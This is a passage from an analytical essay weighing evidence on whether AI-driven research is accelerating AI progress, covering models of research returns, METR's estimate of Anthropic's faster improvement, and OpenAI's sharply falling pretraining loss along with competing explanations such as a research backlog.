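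Davidson and Houlden reach their median r of 1.2 by adjusting an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable researchers, then raise it to 4 to account for improvements after pretraining. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because labs could no longer look for ideas at new scales of hardware, and to 1.2 because ideas will have become harder to find by the time AI automates research.

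The step that deals with experiments, the reduction of r from 4 to 3, is a judgement rather than a measurement. If r had been lowered to 2 instead, the same later steps would have given a final value of about 0.8, and the median simulation would have slowed down instead of accelerating. The model also assumes ρ = 0, and a negative ρ would weaken the acceleration. Cheaper experiments would strengthen it, because the formula holds the supply of experiments constant.

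In Tadepalli's model in *Efficiency vs Capability*, an intelligence explosion requires AI systems both to become more efficient at the research tasks they can already do and to learn the remaining tasks quickly enough that human researchers don't hold them back. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of them, with returns of 1.07, compared with 3.45 for capability. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't show whether small-scale experiments would help.

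People who disagree about how much compute limits AI research sometimes make similar forecasts. Ho leans towards thinking that compute bottlenecks are strong, but gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year. Davidson, who is more optimistic about workarounds, gave 10–40% for an improvement of the same size.

### Anthropic's faster progress

The 2026 records from AI companies are the first chance to check these models against research done largely by AI. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's progress on a capability index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

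The pace of progress can double even if r is 1 or less, because more or better research labour gives a one-time speedup at any value of r. Evidence of an explosion would be a pace that keeps rising as software improves, after subtracting the effect of new chips, and one doubling is too short a record to show that.

Compute grew as well. Lorica reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but experiments use a different part of the budget, which Tadepalli expects to have grown too. With the weights in Greenblatt's model, doubling both labour and experiment compute would double progress, and labour would account for 55% of the increase. That is well below METR's 80% for AI, even before subtracting the effects of new staff or other causes. Anthropic's compute spending nearly quadrupled in a year, but that total includes serving customers, so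 we can't tell from it how much went to experiments.

#### One speed-up or a feedback loop

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that has continued since then. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's doubled about a year later. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration, the leading company should have sped up twice, but each company seems to have sped up only once. Anthropic may have sped up later because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

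Epoch AI also links the 2024 acceleration to reasoning models, but notes that several changes happened at the same time. Progress on one of its four measures didn't accelerate. Models tested on that measure get no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions.

Another commenter replotted Anthropic's data and found that it fits a sudden jump with the Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). If so, part of the apparent acceleration came from introducing a larger family of models. METR's analysis is evidence against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with a smaller acceleration.

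Davidson thinks that even sceptics should take the report as some evidence for an explosion. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he divides the loop into three stages: more capable AI provides more research labour, that labour adds to the total research effort, and that effort produces more capable AI. If AI caused the acceleration, the first stage is stronger than he thought. If it didn't, the same research effort is producing more progress than before, so the last stage is stronger. The argument fails mainly if hiring or experiment compute also grew faster, as Tadepalli suspects.

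Only the middle stage depends on experiments. Davidson changes his mind only slightly about this stage, because the record is evidence only against a very low ceiling on the speed-up. METR saw no obvious bottleneck ahead, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

Those who expect rapid acceleration put more weight on the absence of visible bottlenecks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a simple extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. The AI Futures Project also shortened its forecasts sharply in November 2026, mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. They argue that AI has had a large effect while people still set the direction and judge the results, so removing those human steps should have a larger one. Davidson is less confident and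 thinks it "could still go either way".

None of this evidence isolates the effect of screening ideas in small experiments. Anthropic could have doubled its pace by testing more ideas on small models, writing code faster, wasting fewer large runs, or making more and better tasks for reinforcement learning. The public part of METR's report doesn't include a count of experiments by size, and the capability index measures only the finished models.

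### OpenAI's falling loss

OpenAI's record is closer to what small training runs measure. In November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He proposed loss as a shared measure for deciding when companies should slow down. The loss is measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training.

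Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A scaling law predicts smaller drops each year if compute grows steadily and the recipe stays the same, so a steady increase in compute can't by itself explain the acceleration.

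One candidate is AI research labour. OpenAI used far more of it during this period, with the share of its research compute going to coding agents rising 100-fold in six months. But the number of agents measures effort rather than results. Athanor's agents, for example, spent much of their budget on variants of one recipe.

#### The backlog explanation

A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that ordinary human research could explain the break. According to this account, OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. When it solved these problems in early 2026, it could apply two years of ideas and unused compute within a few months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

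The earlier part of the record supports this. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, with a temporary exception for GPT-4.5, a larger model. If a delay kept loss artificially high during those years, the slow rate from that period is a poor baseline. Assuming the faster rate lasted nine months, loss fell by an average of about 0.05 a year over the whole four years. The recent rate is then about three times that average, instead of seven times the earlier rate.

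The backlog doesn't rule out a large contribution from AI agents, which may have helped to fix the pretraining problems or combine the old ideas. But compute very probably grew along with research labour, since OpenAI planned to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025. The loss record alone isn't enough to separate the effects of compute and labour, or to determine whether small experiments had become more informative.

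Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small. The company also changed how its models divide text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, which might distort comparisons between earlier and later models. This change can't easily explain a break in 2026, but it could have made the earlier years look flatter than they were.

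#### Lower loss and better researchers

Even if pretraining does accelerate, that may not speed up research much. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, who publishes Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), likewise cautions that loss predicts how strong a model will be after pretraining but doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds.

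The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its earlier trend but two broader capability indexes did not. METR researchers hypothesize that this happened because models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

This gap matters more to the feedback loop than the acceleration does. Small pretraining runs predict loss better than they predict almost anything else, so automated screening could be very good at finding changes that lower it. But the loop depends on how much better the resulting AI systems are at research, and the same drop in loss may improve that ability a lot or very little.

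Pachocki expects a burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. OpenAI's next few models will help show whether AI is speeding up progress or the company was mainly catching up on a backlog. If it was catching up, loss should start falling more slowly once it has used its delayed ideas and spare compute. If research done by AI is driving the progress, loss should keep falling quickly, and a strong feedback loop would sustain that rate even in a period when neither training compute nor research compute grew. No leading company has yet gone through such a period, and outsiders could recognise one only if the company published its research compute.
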